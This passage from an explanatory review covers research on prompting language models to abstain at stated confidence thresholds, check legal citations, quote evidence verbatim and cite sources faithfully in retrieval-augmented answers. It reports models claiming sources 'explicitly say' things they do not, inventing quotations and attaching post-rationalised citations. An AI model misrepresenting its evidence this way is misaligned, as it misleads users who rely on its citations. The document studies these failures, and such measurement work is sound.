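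For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which would give a guess a positive expected score at any confidence above 67%. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

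### Errors avoided and correct answers withheld

In an invented set of 100 questions, the model has a 95% chance of being right on 40, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20. If it answers everything, it gets 38 + 16 + 12 + 4 = 70 right on average. The table shows the results if it knows these chances and follows a threshold exactly. In the last column, each wrong answer loses 3 points, whatever the threshold.

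| Rule | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | −20 |
| Answer above 50% | 66 | 14 | 20 | 66% | 82.5% | 24 |
| Answer above 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% | 90% | 36 |
| Answer above 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38% | 95% | 32 |

Compared with always answering, the 75% threshold avoids 24 errors and withholds 16 correct answers. Accuracy falls by 16 percentage points over all questions and rises by 20 over answered ones. Reporting only one of these figures can make the same prompt look harmful or impressive. With a 3-point penalty per error, the threshold avoids 24 × 3 = 72 points in penalties and gives up 16 points from correct answers. Without a penalty, it would only lose the 16 points.

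The same trade-off occurs in real models. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA test to four leading models of late 2025, without search instructions or a stated scoring rule. They then tried a consistency check in which the model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The table's figures for wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's scores. The last column gives the score when each error loses one point, first without telling the model about the penalty and then with the penalty stated in the prompt. It does not include the consistency check.

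| Model | Right / wrong, ordinary answers | Right / wrong, with consistency check | Score, rule unstated / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 / 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 / 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 / 0.14 |

The consistency check lowered GPT-5's error rate by about 30 points and its rate of correct answers by 7 points. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, this would appear as a decline. Accuracy can also mislead in comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, although it was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

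The consistency check requires extra calls to the model, but the last column shows that just stating the rule in the prompt raised every model's score by 3 to 20 points per hundred questions. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

All four models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but still not enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, they all scored below zero under the stated rule, so they would have done better by never answering. With the 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct.

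### The number in the prompt and the decision to answer

Small open models barely respond to the number. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), taken from different stages of training. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' rule, with or without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

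| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

The extra line made the model abstain far more often. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention with the line and slightly lowered it without the line. The model abstained just as often when the prompt asked for a lenient standard, so a user who saw only the 91% abstention rate at a threshold of 75% might wrongly conclude that it was applying a strict one.

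When Moon replaced the scoring rule with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model did not know, abstention was also much higher than for the plain question (55% versus 4%). An instruction to keep the reply short had no such effect, so naming abstention as an option probably mattered more than restricting the format. Permission had less effect in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, where it barely changed how often GPT-OSS-20B left out DOIs.

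Moon's figures imply that the models would have got about 47 of every 100 questions right if forced to answer. With the extra line and a 75% threshold, they answered about 9 and got between 7 and 8 right. They therefore avoided more than 50 errors but withheld about 40 correct answers. With a penalty of 3 points per error, this is still far better than answering everything, which would score 47 − 53 × 3 = −112, but it would be nearly useless to someone who wants help with a quiz.

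### Confidence that does not govern the answer

A stated threshold can work only if the model estimates its chance of being right and compares that estimate with the threshold. Moon checked this by asking the models, after they had answered, how likely they were to be correct. If decisions followed stated confidence, the models would answer every question on which their confidence exceeded the threshold and none of the others, so the answer rates for the two groups would differ by 100 percentage points. The actual difference averaged 6 points across the ten versions where Moon could measure it. Part of the problem was that the models reported very high confidence in nearly everything.

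In another test, Moon told the model the probability that its answer was correct, so the model didn't have to estimate it. A model told that its answer had an 80% chance of being right should give it under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. On average, a model also abstained at one of the five thresholds tested but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of questions, which would make no sense if its estimate of its own chances stayed the same.

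In the eight other open models Moon tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than 5 percentage points when the extra line was present. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, adjusted their decisions to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, but hardly did so when they had to judge their own answers.

Moon also summarises *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), in which large commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence helped predict when they would abstain. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right and GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold. The threshold seems to have influenced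 how often GPT-4o abstained without serving as a cut-off.

Other models erred in the opposite direction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for wrong answers grew, and their average scores became negative, especially on hard questions. The models kept answering even after the researchers added a sentence telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot easily make models act on their confidence.

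These results are consistent with each other if the wording controls a model's general tendency to abstain more reliably than it sets a precise standard. The stated threshold had some effect on the capable models that Kalai and colleagues tested, and the newer models that have replaced them may follow it better. A user can test this by running the same questions at several thresholds. If the share of questions answered doesn't fall as the threshold rises, the model isn't following the threshold.

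### Training and external thresholds

Training could teach a model to follow the stated threshold, but early attempts had trouble with thresholds the model had not seen. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, which rose to over 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer training method whose developers say it does teach models to adapt their decisions to a target in the prompt.

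Another option is to have a program decide whether to withhold an answer. Moon had each small model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. The program used questions with known answers to convert the probability of "True" into an estimated chance of being right, and withheld any answer whose estimate fell below a threshold. With a 50% threshold, this procedure answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. Per 100 questions, that is about 33 correct answers and 13 errors, compared with 6 correct answers and 1 error.

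The procedure scored higher mainly because it answered more questions; Moon found no clear evidence that it was better at choosing which ones to answer. Its performance also depended on the questions used to calibrate it. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another trivia collection, at a 75% threshold, the procedure answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by answering none.

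## Demanding evidence when the source text is supplied

When the source is in the prompt, a model doesn't need to recall it, so an instruction to check or quote the text can change how closely the model reads. This was impossible in *Mata v. Avianca*, where the model had no source text. But a model with the right page in its prompt can still judge a claim by its general topic rather than by what the page says.

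### The right case and the wrong page

The most detailed test is Verma's experiment on checking legal citations. Each model received a paragraph from a court opinion or a brief, with one citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or of the whole cited opinion if the citation named no page. The model had to say whether the text supported the claim and explain why. Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 ran with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations.

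Verma treated the original citations as sound and altered them in three ways to create bad ones. The table gives the range of detection rates (the share of altered citations a model flagged) with a plain prompt.

| What Verma changed | Detected in opinions | Detected in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| The case, replaced with one from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| The case, replaced with another cited earlier in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
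| Only the page number | 37–61% | 52–83% |

A wrong case is easy to notice because its text usually concerns something else, but a wrong page of the right case is harder to notice because it comes from the same dispute and often discusses the same law.

Models also flagged sound citations, with false positive rates from 4% to 44% on opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages.

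In one example, an opinion quotes a ruling on Donald Trump's casino securities for the rule that courts must analyse statements in context. The quoted words are on page 364. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos and contains no such rule. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and claimed that the case "explicitly says" a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context.

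In about two thirds of its explanations for the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 also claimed to have found the supporting words. Some of those words may have come from elsewhere in the prompt or from training. For example, GPT-5 claimed to have found the rule that *Gross v. FBL*, an age discrimination case, is known for, but the paragraph under review also stated that rule. When a missed citation came with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, and a simple text search would have caught those errors.

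### Telling the model to check the page

Verma then wrote a stricter "page-grounded" prompt to address these failures. It required the model to reject a citation if a quotation attributed to the source did not appear in the supplied text, to judge that text rather than the case in general, and to distinguish a shared topic from support for the specific claim. It also warned against claiming that a page "expressly states" something unless the page contained the statement or a close paraphrase of it, and included an example of a citation to the right case but the wrong page.

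Detection of wrong pages rose in every configuration, by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5's detection rate rose by 14.1 points on opinions and briefs with a direct quotation and by 10.5 points on those without one, so the improvement did not come only from matching quotations.

False positives also rose, by 1 to 25 points. A model that flagged citations at random would flag bad and sound ones at the same rate, so the detection rate minus the false positive rate roughly measures how well a model distinguishes them. The table shows the results for the plain prompt, then the page-grounded one, in per cent or percentage points.

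| Model | Wrong pages detected, opinions | False positives, opinions | Difference, opinions | Difference, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 / 51.5 | 4.1 / 5.1 | 32.4 / 46.4 | 48.6 / 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9 / 57.6 | 12.8 / 18.8 | 35.1 / 38.8 | 40.1 / 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 / 77.5 | 34.9 / 49.3 | 25.7 / 28.2 | 28.8 / 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 / 68.8 | 11.6 / 16.9 | 43.9 / 51.9 | 62.6 / 68.5 |
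| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 / 66.3 | 15.6 / 22.6 | 32.9 / 43.7 | 49.4 / 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 / 73.2 | 13.1 / 19.5 | 46.7 / 53.7 | 67.6 / 67.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 / 77.9 | 11.9 / 36.4 | 47.3 / 41.5 | 62.8 / 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 / 67.7 | 11.0 / 13.7 | 45.3 / 54.0 | 70.8 / 70.2 |

The difference rose in thirteen of the fourteen configurations on opinions and in eleven on briefs. Verma concluded that the prompt made models more sceptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got worse on both opinions and briefs, but not Claude Opus 4.6, which improved by 14 points on opinions and nearly 22 on briefs.

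### Better judgement or a lower bar for suspicion

A larger difference doesn't prove that a model judges better. A cautious model flags only the citations it doubts most. If it lowers its bar, the next citations it flags may still be bad more often than sound ones are, and the difference grows without any improvement in judgement. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate judgement from caution, offers a correction:

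d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model only becomes more suspicious, d′ stays the same, provided its suspicion of sound citations and its suspicion of bad ones follow bell curves of equal width.

On opinions, d′ rises from 1.39 to 1.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and falls from 1.41 to 1.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stays at 1.08 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a lower threshold for flagging citations could alone explain that model's extra catches. d′ rises in twelve of the fourteen configurations on opinions and in eleven on briefs. Most models apparently became both better at telling the citations apart and more likely to flag one.

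The downside of flagging more citations depends on how many are bad. Suppose a document has 100 citations, 10 of them to the wrong page. At the rates for opinions, with the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about five bad citations instead of four and flag about five sound ones instead of four. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch eight instead of six, but it would flag 33 sound citations instead of 11, and someone would have to check them all.

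These calculations have two weaknesses. The false positive rates appear to cover all sound citations, but the wrong-page test could only use citations that name a page, which made up 36% of the case citations in the opinions and 23% in the briefs. If the stricter prompt made models especially likely to flag sound citations of this kind, the false positive rate for them would be higher than the table shows. The briefs also supplied at most 145 wrong-page examples, too few to draw firm conclusions from small changes.

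Verma designed the prompt after studying GPT-5's mistakes in the same experiment, and the new example in the prompt is a shortened version of one of the altered citations in the test. One repeated example can't explain gains of this size, but the prompt may work less well on documents that Verma didn't use to design it.

The labels are also uncertain. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection, and on average agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some "wrong" pages may still support the claim, and some of the original citations may have been bad, in which case a model that flagged them was right.

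A small side test suggests that the prompt can sometimes raise detection without raising false positives. The test used citations to cases that a later court had "distinguished", meaning it had explained why the earlier ruling did not apply. Detection rose and false positives fell in six of the fourteen configurations. But each false positive rate came from only 24 to 27 sound citations, so a single citation moved it by about four percentage points.

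Turning on extended reasoning had a cleaner effect than changing the prompt. With the plain prompt, it raised GPT-5.4's detection on opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and lowered false positives from 15.6% to 13.1%. On briefs, reasoning and the stricter prompt each raised the difference by about 18 points, but using both added almost nothing beyond either one alone. Reasoning could help here because the prompt contained what the model needed to work out the answer, as in a multiplication problem.

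### Finding the evidence before giving the answer

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model to find the evidence before answering a question from a set of passages improves its choice of evidence, its answer or both. The study used three small open models, SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B.

The first task came from FEVER, a collection of claims for fact checking. The model received a claim and several sentences, some of them irrelevant. It had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient, and list the sentences it relied on. The second task used two-step questions from HotpotQA and also required an answer and the supporting sentences. Judging from the scores, there were about 500 claims and 200 questions.

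The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that put the evidence first. The evidence score (F1) rises when a model selects the right sentences and falls when it includes wrong ones. The joint score is high only when the answer and the evidence are both good. All scores are out of 100.

| Task and model | Answer score, ordinary / evidence first | Evidence score, ordinary / evidence first | Joint score, ordinary / evidence first |
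|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, SmolLM2 | 44.0 / 53.0 | 10.2 / 12.8 | 3.6 / 2.2 |
| Claims, Qwen3 | 92.0 / 90.2 | 90.7 / 88.3 | 91.0 / 89.4 |
| Claims, Mistral | 59.8 / 61.0 | 60.1 / 62.0 | 59.2 / 60.8 |
| Questions, SmolLM2 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 19.2 / 18.5 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Questions, Qwen3 | 72.4 / 71.6 | 77.3 / 79.2 | 57.5 / 57.5 |
| Questions, Mistral | 54.1 / 52.8 | 63.6 / 62.5 | 38.0 / 36.4 |

Evidence selection improved in three of the six comparisons, by at most three points. Answers improved in two. Only Mistral improved on all three scores on the claims task, and its accuracy gain was about six claims out of 500. On the two-step questions, Qwen3 chose slightly better evidence but gave slightly worse answers, and its joint score did not change.

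SmolLM2's nine-point gain on claims came entirely from those with insufficient evidence. It correctly identified 95% of these with the evidence-first prompt, up from 38%. Its success on supported claims fell from 94% to 64%, and it identified none of the refuted claims with either prompt. The model seems to have become more likely to call the evidence insufficient, and its lower joint score suggests that it wasn't reading the evidence any better.

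Qwen3 also moved in that direction, becoming better at recognising insufficient evidence (from 92% to 97%) but worse at recognising refuted claims (from 92% to 80%). The page-grounded prompt caused a similar increase in suspicion, but here the change brought Qwen3 no overall gain.

Telling a model which kind of evidence to look for had a larger effect. When the prompt emphasised refuting evidence, Mistral recognised 30% of refuted claims instead of 11%, but its success on supported claims fell from 71% to 38%, and overall accuracy dropped by more than five points. A user who asks only for evidence against a claim may get a verdict biased against it, even when the model has all the relevant sentences.

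These results come from small models and one set of hand-written prompts. Kim and colleagues also kept the output format the same, so a model told to find the evidence first may still have written its answer first. A format that put the evidence before the answer would have tested the idea more directly.

*Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis (Serafeimidi, 2025), also found little benefit from elaborate prompts. It compared eight prompt styles on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with the evidence supplied. Another language model scored from 1 to 5 how well each explanation matched the evidence. The plainest prompt scored highest in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, though most differences were small. That prompt already told the model to rely solely on the evidence, so the elaborate versions had less to add.

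One elaborate prompt required three arguments for and three against each claim. On claims that depended on several pieces of evidence, it reduced Llama's accuracy to 38%, the lowest of the eight prompt styles. Like a demand for exactly five references, this quota applies whether or not the evidence contains that many arguments.

Serafeimidi then put a wrong verdict in the prompt. When the prompt described claims as false, GPT-4o-mini wrongly adopted that verdict on 47% to 73% of claims with most prompt styles. The AI grader's scores for its explanations barely changed, staying around 4.3 to 4.5 even for styles that often led it to a wrong verdict. A high score therefore did not show that the evidence had led the model to the right conclusion.

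### Getting the model to copy quotations exactly

A demand for verbatim quotations is easier to check because a program can search the supplied text for each one. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) asked a model for such quotations from 300 US National Transportation Safety Board accident reports. The model had to sort the events, hazards and other factors in each report into eight categories, identify causal relations between them, copy its evidence word for word, and return everything in a fixed, machine-readable format.

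They compared four prompts. One contained only instructions, another added one worked example, and a third added four fixed examples. The "retrieval-grounded" prompt also had four examples, which a program selected from a pool of twelve for their similarity to the report. Despite its name, this prompt gave the model no extra evidence about the accident. The table gives the results for SmolLM2-1.7B in per cent. The last column is an F1 score for how well the extracted items matched those that human experts identified.

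| Prompt | Outputs fully in the required format | Quotations found word for word in the report | Match with experts' items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 9.7 | no usable quotations | 3.7 |
| One example | 53.3 | 51.8 | 30.8 |
| Four fixed examples | 42.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Four similar examples | 33.3 | 59.5 | 32.3 |

When given only instructions to quote, SmolLM2 produced no usable quotations in 300 attempts, and 71% of its outputs ran to the length limit. Adding one worked example made a large difference to both the format and the extraction.

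The prompt with one example gave the best formatting, and the prompt with four similar examples gave the most exact quotations. Compared with four fixed examples, four similar examples raised the share of exact quotations by 5.4 percentage points (confidence interval 1.9 to 8.9) but lowered the share of fully correct formats by 9.3 points (1.3 to 17.0). The extracted items matched the experts' only 0.8 points better, a gain that could easily be chance. A developer who judged these prompts by formatting would therefore have chosen the one-example prompt, whose quotations were the least exact of the three prompts that produced any.

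Even with the best prompt, about 40% of the quotations did not appear word for word in the report the model was given. Some of these may have been faithful paraphrases. Nanyonga and colleagues did not check whether each quotation supported its item, so even an exact quotation could be irrelevant.

The trade-off between formatting and exact quotation may be specific to this very small model. The larger Qwen3-8B, tested on 35 of the reports, produced its best formatting with the four similar examples (86% of outputs) and its most exact quotations with instructions only (79% matched the report). These figures are rough because the reports were just the first ones processed, but Qwen3-8B could clearly follow the instruction to quote without seeing an example.

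### When a quotation leads to the wrong verdict

An accurate quote can still mislead a model if the passage supports only part of a claim. Katranidis and Barany (2024) found this in *FaaF*, using models that are now obsolete. People judged whether passages supported 281 factual statements, and models then judged the same statements by filling in a form. In one version of the form, the model entered only "True" or "False". In another, the model had to copy an exact excerpt supporting the statement before entering each verdict.

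GPT-3.5 had written three passages for each of 50 questions, one using the relevant Wikipedia text, one from memory, and one after being told to give an incomplete answer. All the statements came from the first passage, so it supported all of them. The passage written from memory supported 31% of them, and the incomplete one supported 9%. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts without and with the excerpt field.

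| Model | Passage based on Wikipedia | Passage written from memory | Incomplete passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.0 / 1.0 | 23.1 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 15.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.0 / 0.7 | 22.4 / 15.6 | 8.5 / 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.7 / 0.7 | 28.8 / 30.6 | 14.9 / 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.2 / 0.3 | 15.3 / 24.1 | 6.7 / 5.0 |

When the passage came from memory, asking for an excerpt reduced errors for one of the two strongest models, GPT-4-turbo, and increased them for the other, Claude 3 Opus. For Opus, the request prevented about eight errors on the Wikipedia-based passages and five on the incomplete ones, but added about 25 on those written from memory.

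One statement with an added error defined the "human climate niche" as the climate conditions that had supported human life over the past thousand years. The passage described it only as the range of conditions in which humans can thrive and didn't mention a thousand years. Claude 3 Opus correctly rejected the statement when the field for an excerpt was left out, but when the field was included, it copied the sentence about conditions in which humans can thrive and then answered "True".

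The excerpt was genuine and on topic, and it supported half of the statement. Once Opus had copied it, the text before the verdict was a definition very similar to the one Opus had to judge. This was less likely with an incomplete passage, which often contained nothing similar to copy. Katranidis and Barany found that an empty field could then help the model reject an unsupported statement.

The GPT error rates call for some caution because they leave out verdicts that the program could not read. When GPT models left the excerpt blank, they sometimes left the verdict blank too. GPT-3.5-turbo lost 71 of 281 verdicts this way on the incomplete passages, and GPT-4-turbo lost 15. The missing verdicts were probably for statements the model had found no support for, so many would have been correct rejections. The Claude models returned every verdict, which makes the increase in Opus's errors easier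 to interpret.

Anthropic's advice to extract quotations before starting a task therefore works best when the document contains what the task needs. When the document contains only something similar, asking which parts of the claim the quotation does not support might catch errors like Opus's, though Katranidis and Barany did not test that wording. They tested a third option, "Not clear from the given passage", which counted as a rejection. On passages written from memory, it lowered the error rate from 22.4% to 17.7% for GPT-4-turbo and from 15.3% to 14.5% for Claude 3 Opus. When the form included both the third option and the field for an excerpt, Opus's error rate rose to 20.9%.

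## Citations attached after the answer is chosen

A post-rationalised citation is one attached after the model's answer is already fixed. It can pass every check except whether the model used the source to reach that answer. Suppose a pharmacist asks for the standard dose of a drug, and the model produces 100 mg from its training, then cites the hospital's guideline, which lists the same dose.

The pharmacist can still confirm the dose by opening the guideline. But treating the citation as the reason for the answer could mislead her. She may expect the answer to change when the hospital revises its guideline, even though a model that relies on memory may keep giving 100 mg. She may also trust the number because she trusts the hospital, although it came from an unknown page in the training data. And if another retrieved document lists 10 mg, a model that only searches for support for its answer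 may leave that out.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the claim and causally affects it. If citations are faithful, changing the relevant information in a cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. Adding an irrelevant document should also leave the citations unchanged, as long as the answer stays the same. The researchers tested the second prediction.

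### Planting the answer in an unrelated document

They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the model received five short Wikipedia passages with each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers with citations. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2.
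2. The researchers copy the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of an unrelated passage. In this example, the passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They add the doctored passage to the original five and ask again.
4. They check whether the same words reappear in the answer and whether the model now cites the doctored passage for them. In this case it cited passages 1, 2 and the one about Nixon.

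The researchers repeated the test with two other kinds of passage: those the model had classified as relevant but not cited, and those it had cited for a different statement. The original words reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases, depending on the kind of passage. The researchers discarded the rest, because citations for different statements can't be compared. The model cited the doctored passage in 116 of the remaining 936 cases (12%) when the passage was unrelated. The rate was 57% for relevant but uncited passages and 55% for passages cited for a different statement.

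The model cannot have learned who played Apollo Creed from a passage about Nixon, so the test shows that Command R+ sometimes cites a passage just because it contains the right words. It doesn't show that the original citations were post-rationalised, because the model may have found the actor's name in passages 1 and 2 and then cited every other passage that contained it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports that Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average.

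The results for relevant passages are harder to interpret, because adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage that already discusses the cast of *Rocky* may make it look like real support. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited the doctored passage and gave it only that passage. The model reproduced its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had the sources it first cited. They conclude that most doctored passages did not contain the claim. But the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from the original sources, so the comparison is weak.

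Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not verify the test's assumption that an extra passage doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. Cohere's standard prompt may have encouraged post-rationalisation too, because it has the model write an answer without citations and then a second version with them. As with GopherCite, though, the documents were in the input throughout and could have shaped the first version.

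### Adding a control

The test counts how often a model cites the doctored passage, but not how often it would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control in September 2026:

Attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The original test with unrelated passages most clearly needed a control, because it both added an out-of-place passage and put the answer's words in it. Either change could have led the models to cite the passage. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran 7,625 cases with an unrelated passage but no planted words. The models cited the passage in only 17 of them, so nearly all of the effect came from the words.

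No new run is needed to know that the control rate is zero for a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and Khan and Bhuyan set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so the models would repeat their original answers.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages for having been cited, so the control rate was 100% when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. By the same count, the baseline model cited 79% to 90% of the doctored passages, which would look like frequent post-rationalisation without the control. Wallat and colleagues described a stricter count that included only citations for the planted statement itself, so this problem does not necessarily undermine their 55% figure.

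### One citation in seven

The baseline model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The prompt required it to answer only from five numbered passages, to end each sentence with exactly one citation, and to say "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. Because each sentence gets only one citation, the model can cite the doctored passage only by dropping the original source.

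In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

The other three models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their developers trained them to search for information and answer questions, mainly by rewarding final answers that matched a reference. The table gives the attributable rate, in per cent, for retrieved passages the model did not cite. RAGTruth uses text from the web, and the other datasets use Wikipedia.

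| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the baseline result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate was one in eleven on QAMPARI and about one in eight across all three datasets (145 of 1,123 claims). The researchers could not determine whether the rate was lower on RAGTruth because of the web text or the longer answers.

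These figures measure only the shares of citations that moved to the doctored passage. The test would miss post-rationalisation if a model answered from memory, cited the article about Ledger because it matched best, and kept that citation after the words were planted in the doctored passage. The test could also overcount, because a model that cites the doctored passage once it contains those words may be clumsily trying to follow the instruction to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurred.

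Rewarding correct answers did not detectably lower the rate. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the baseline on any dataset. R-Search's rate was higher on all four, but significantly so only on RAGTruth (3.0 percentage points, confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from training.

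This result makes sense because a model that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer. It may not hold when models search for themselves, since Khan and Bhuyan switched off search and gave every model the same passages. They propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, but have not tried this.

### Where the figure of 57% comes from

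The claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from Wallat and colleagues (2024). It has been attributed to *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), which does not report the figure but cites the 2024 paper for the idea of post-rationalisation.

Dassen and colleagues measured support instead. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. As a deliberate example of an unsupported citation, their introduction cites Shakespeare's *Sonnets* for the claim that citations increase readers' trust, and they disclose in a closing note that the citation is false.

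The table compares what each rate counts.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues, unrelated passage | The model cites the doctored passage, alone or with others | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Wallat and colleagues, relevant but uncited passage | The same | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Khan and Bhuyan, unrelated passage, Natural Questions | The model cites the doctored passage in place of the original | 40 of 371 (11%) |
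| Khan and Bhuyan, retrieved but uncited passage, Natural Questions | The same | 52 of 371 (14%) |
| Dassen and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | The cited document does not support the sentence | 93 of 301 (31%) |
| Dassen and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | The same | 107 of 572 (19%) |

The two planting tests gave nearly the same results for unrelated passages, so they conflict over passages on the right topic. The new control cannot explain this conflict, because the control rate for those passages is zero. Part of the gap comes from the cases Wallat and colleagues discarded. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared. Counting all 702 of Wallat and colleagues' cases the same way would lower their 57% to 39%.

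The limit of one citation per sentence probably explains much of the remaining difference. Command R+ could add a plausible passage next to its real sources, while Qwen had to choose between them. The models, prompts and planted words also differed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The 57% figure is the share of planted passages of one kind that were cited when the original words reappeared, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The published version's conclusion, which refers to 57% of "such insertions", is more accurate than its abstract.

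### Removing a source

Planting words tests what attracts a citation, but removing a document is a more direct test of whether the answer depended on it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two articles the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One of the cited articles had little measurable influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example, and a change in citations alone counted as influence.

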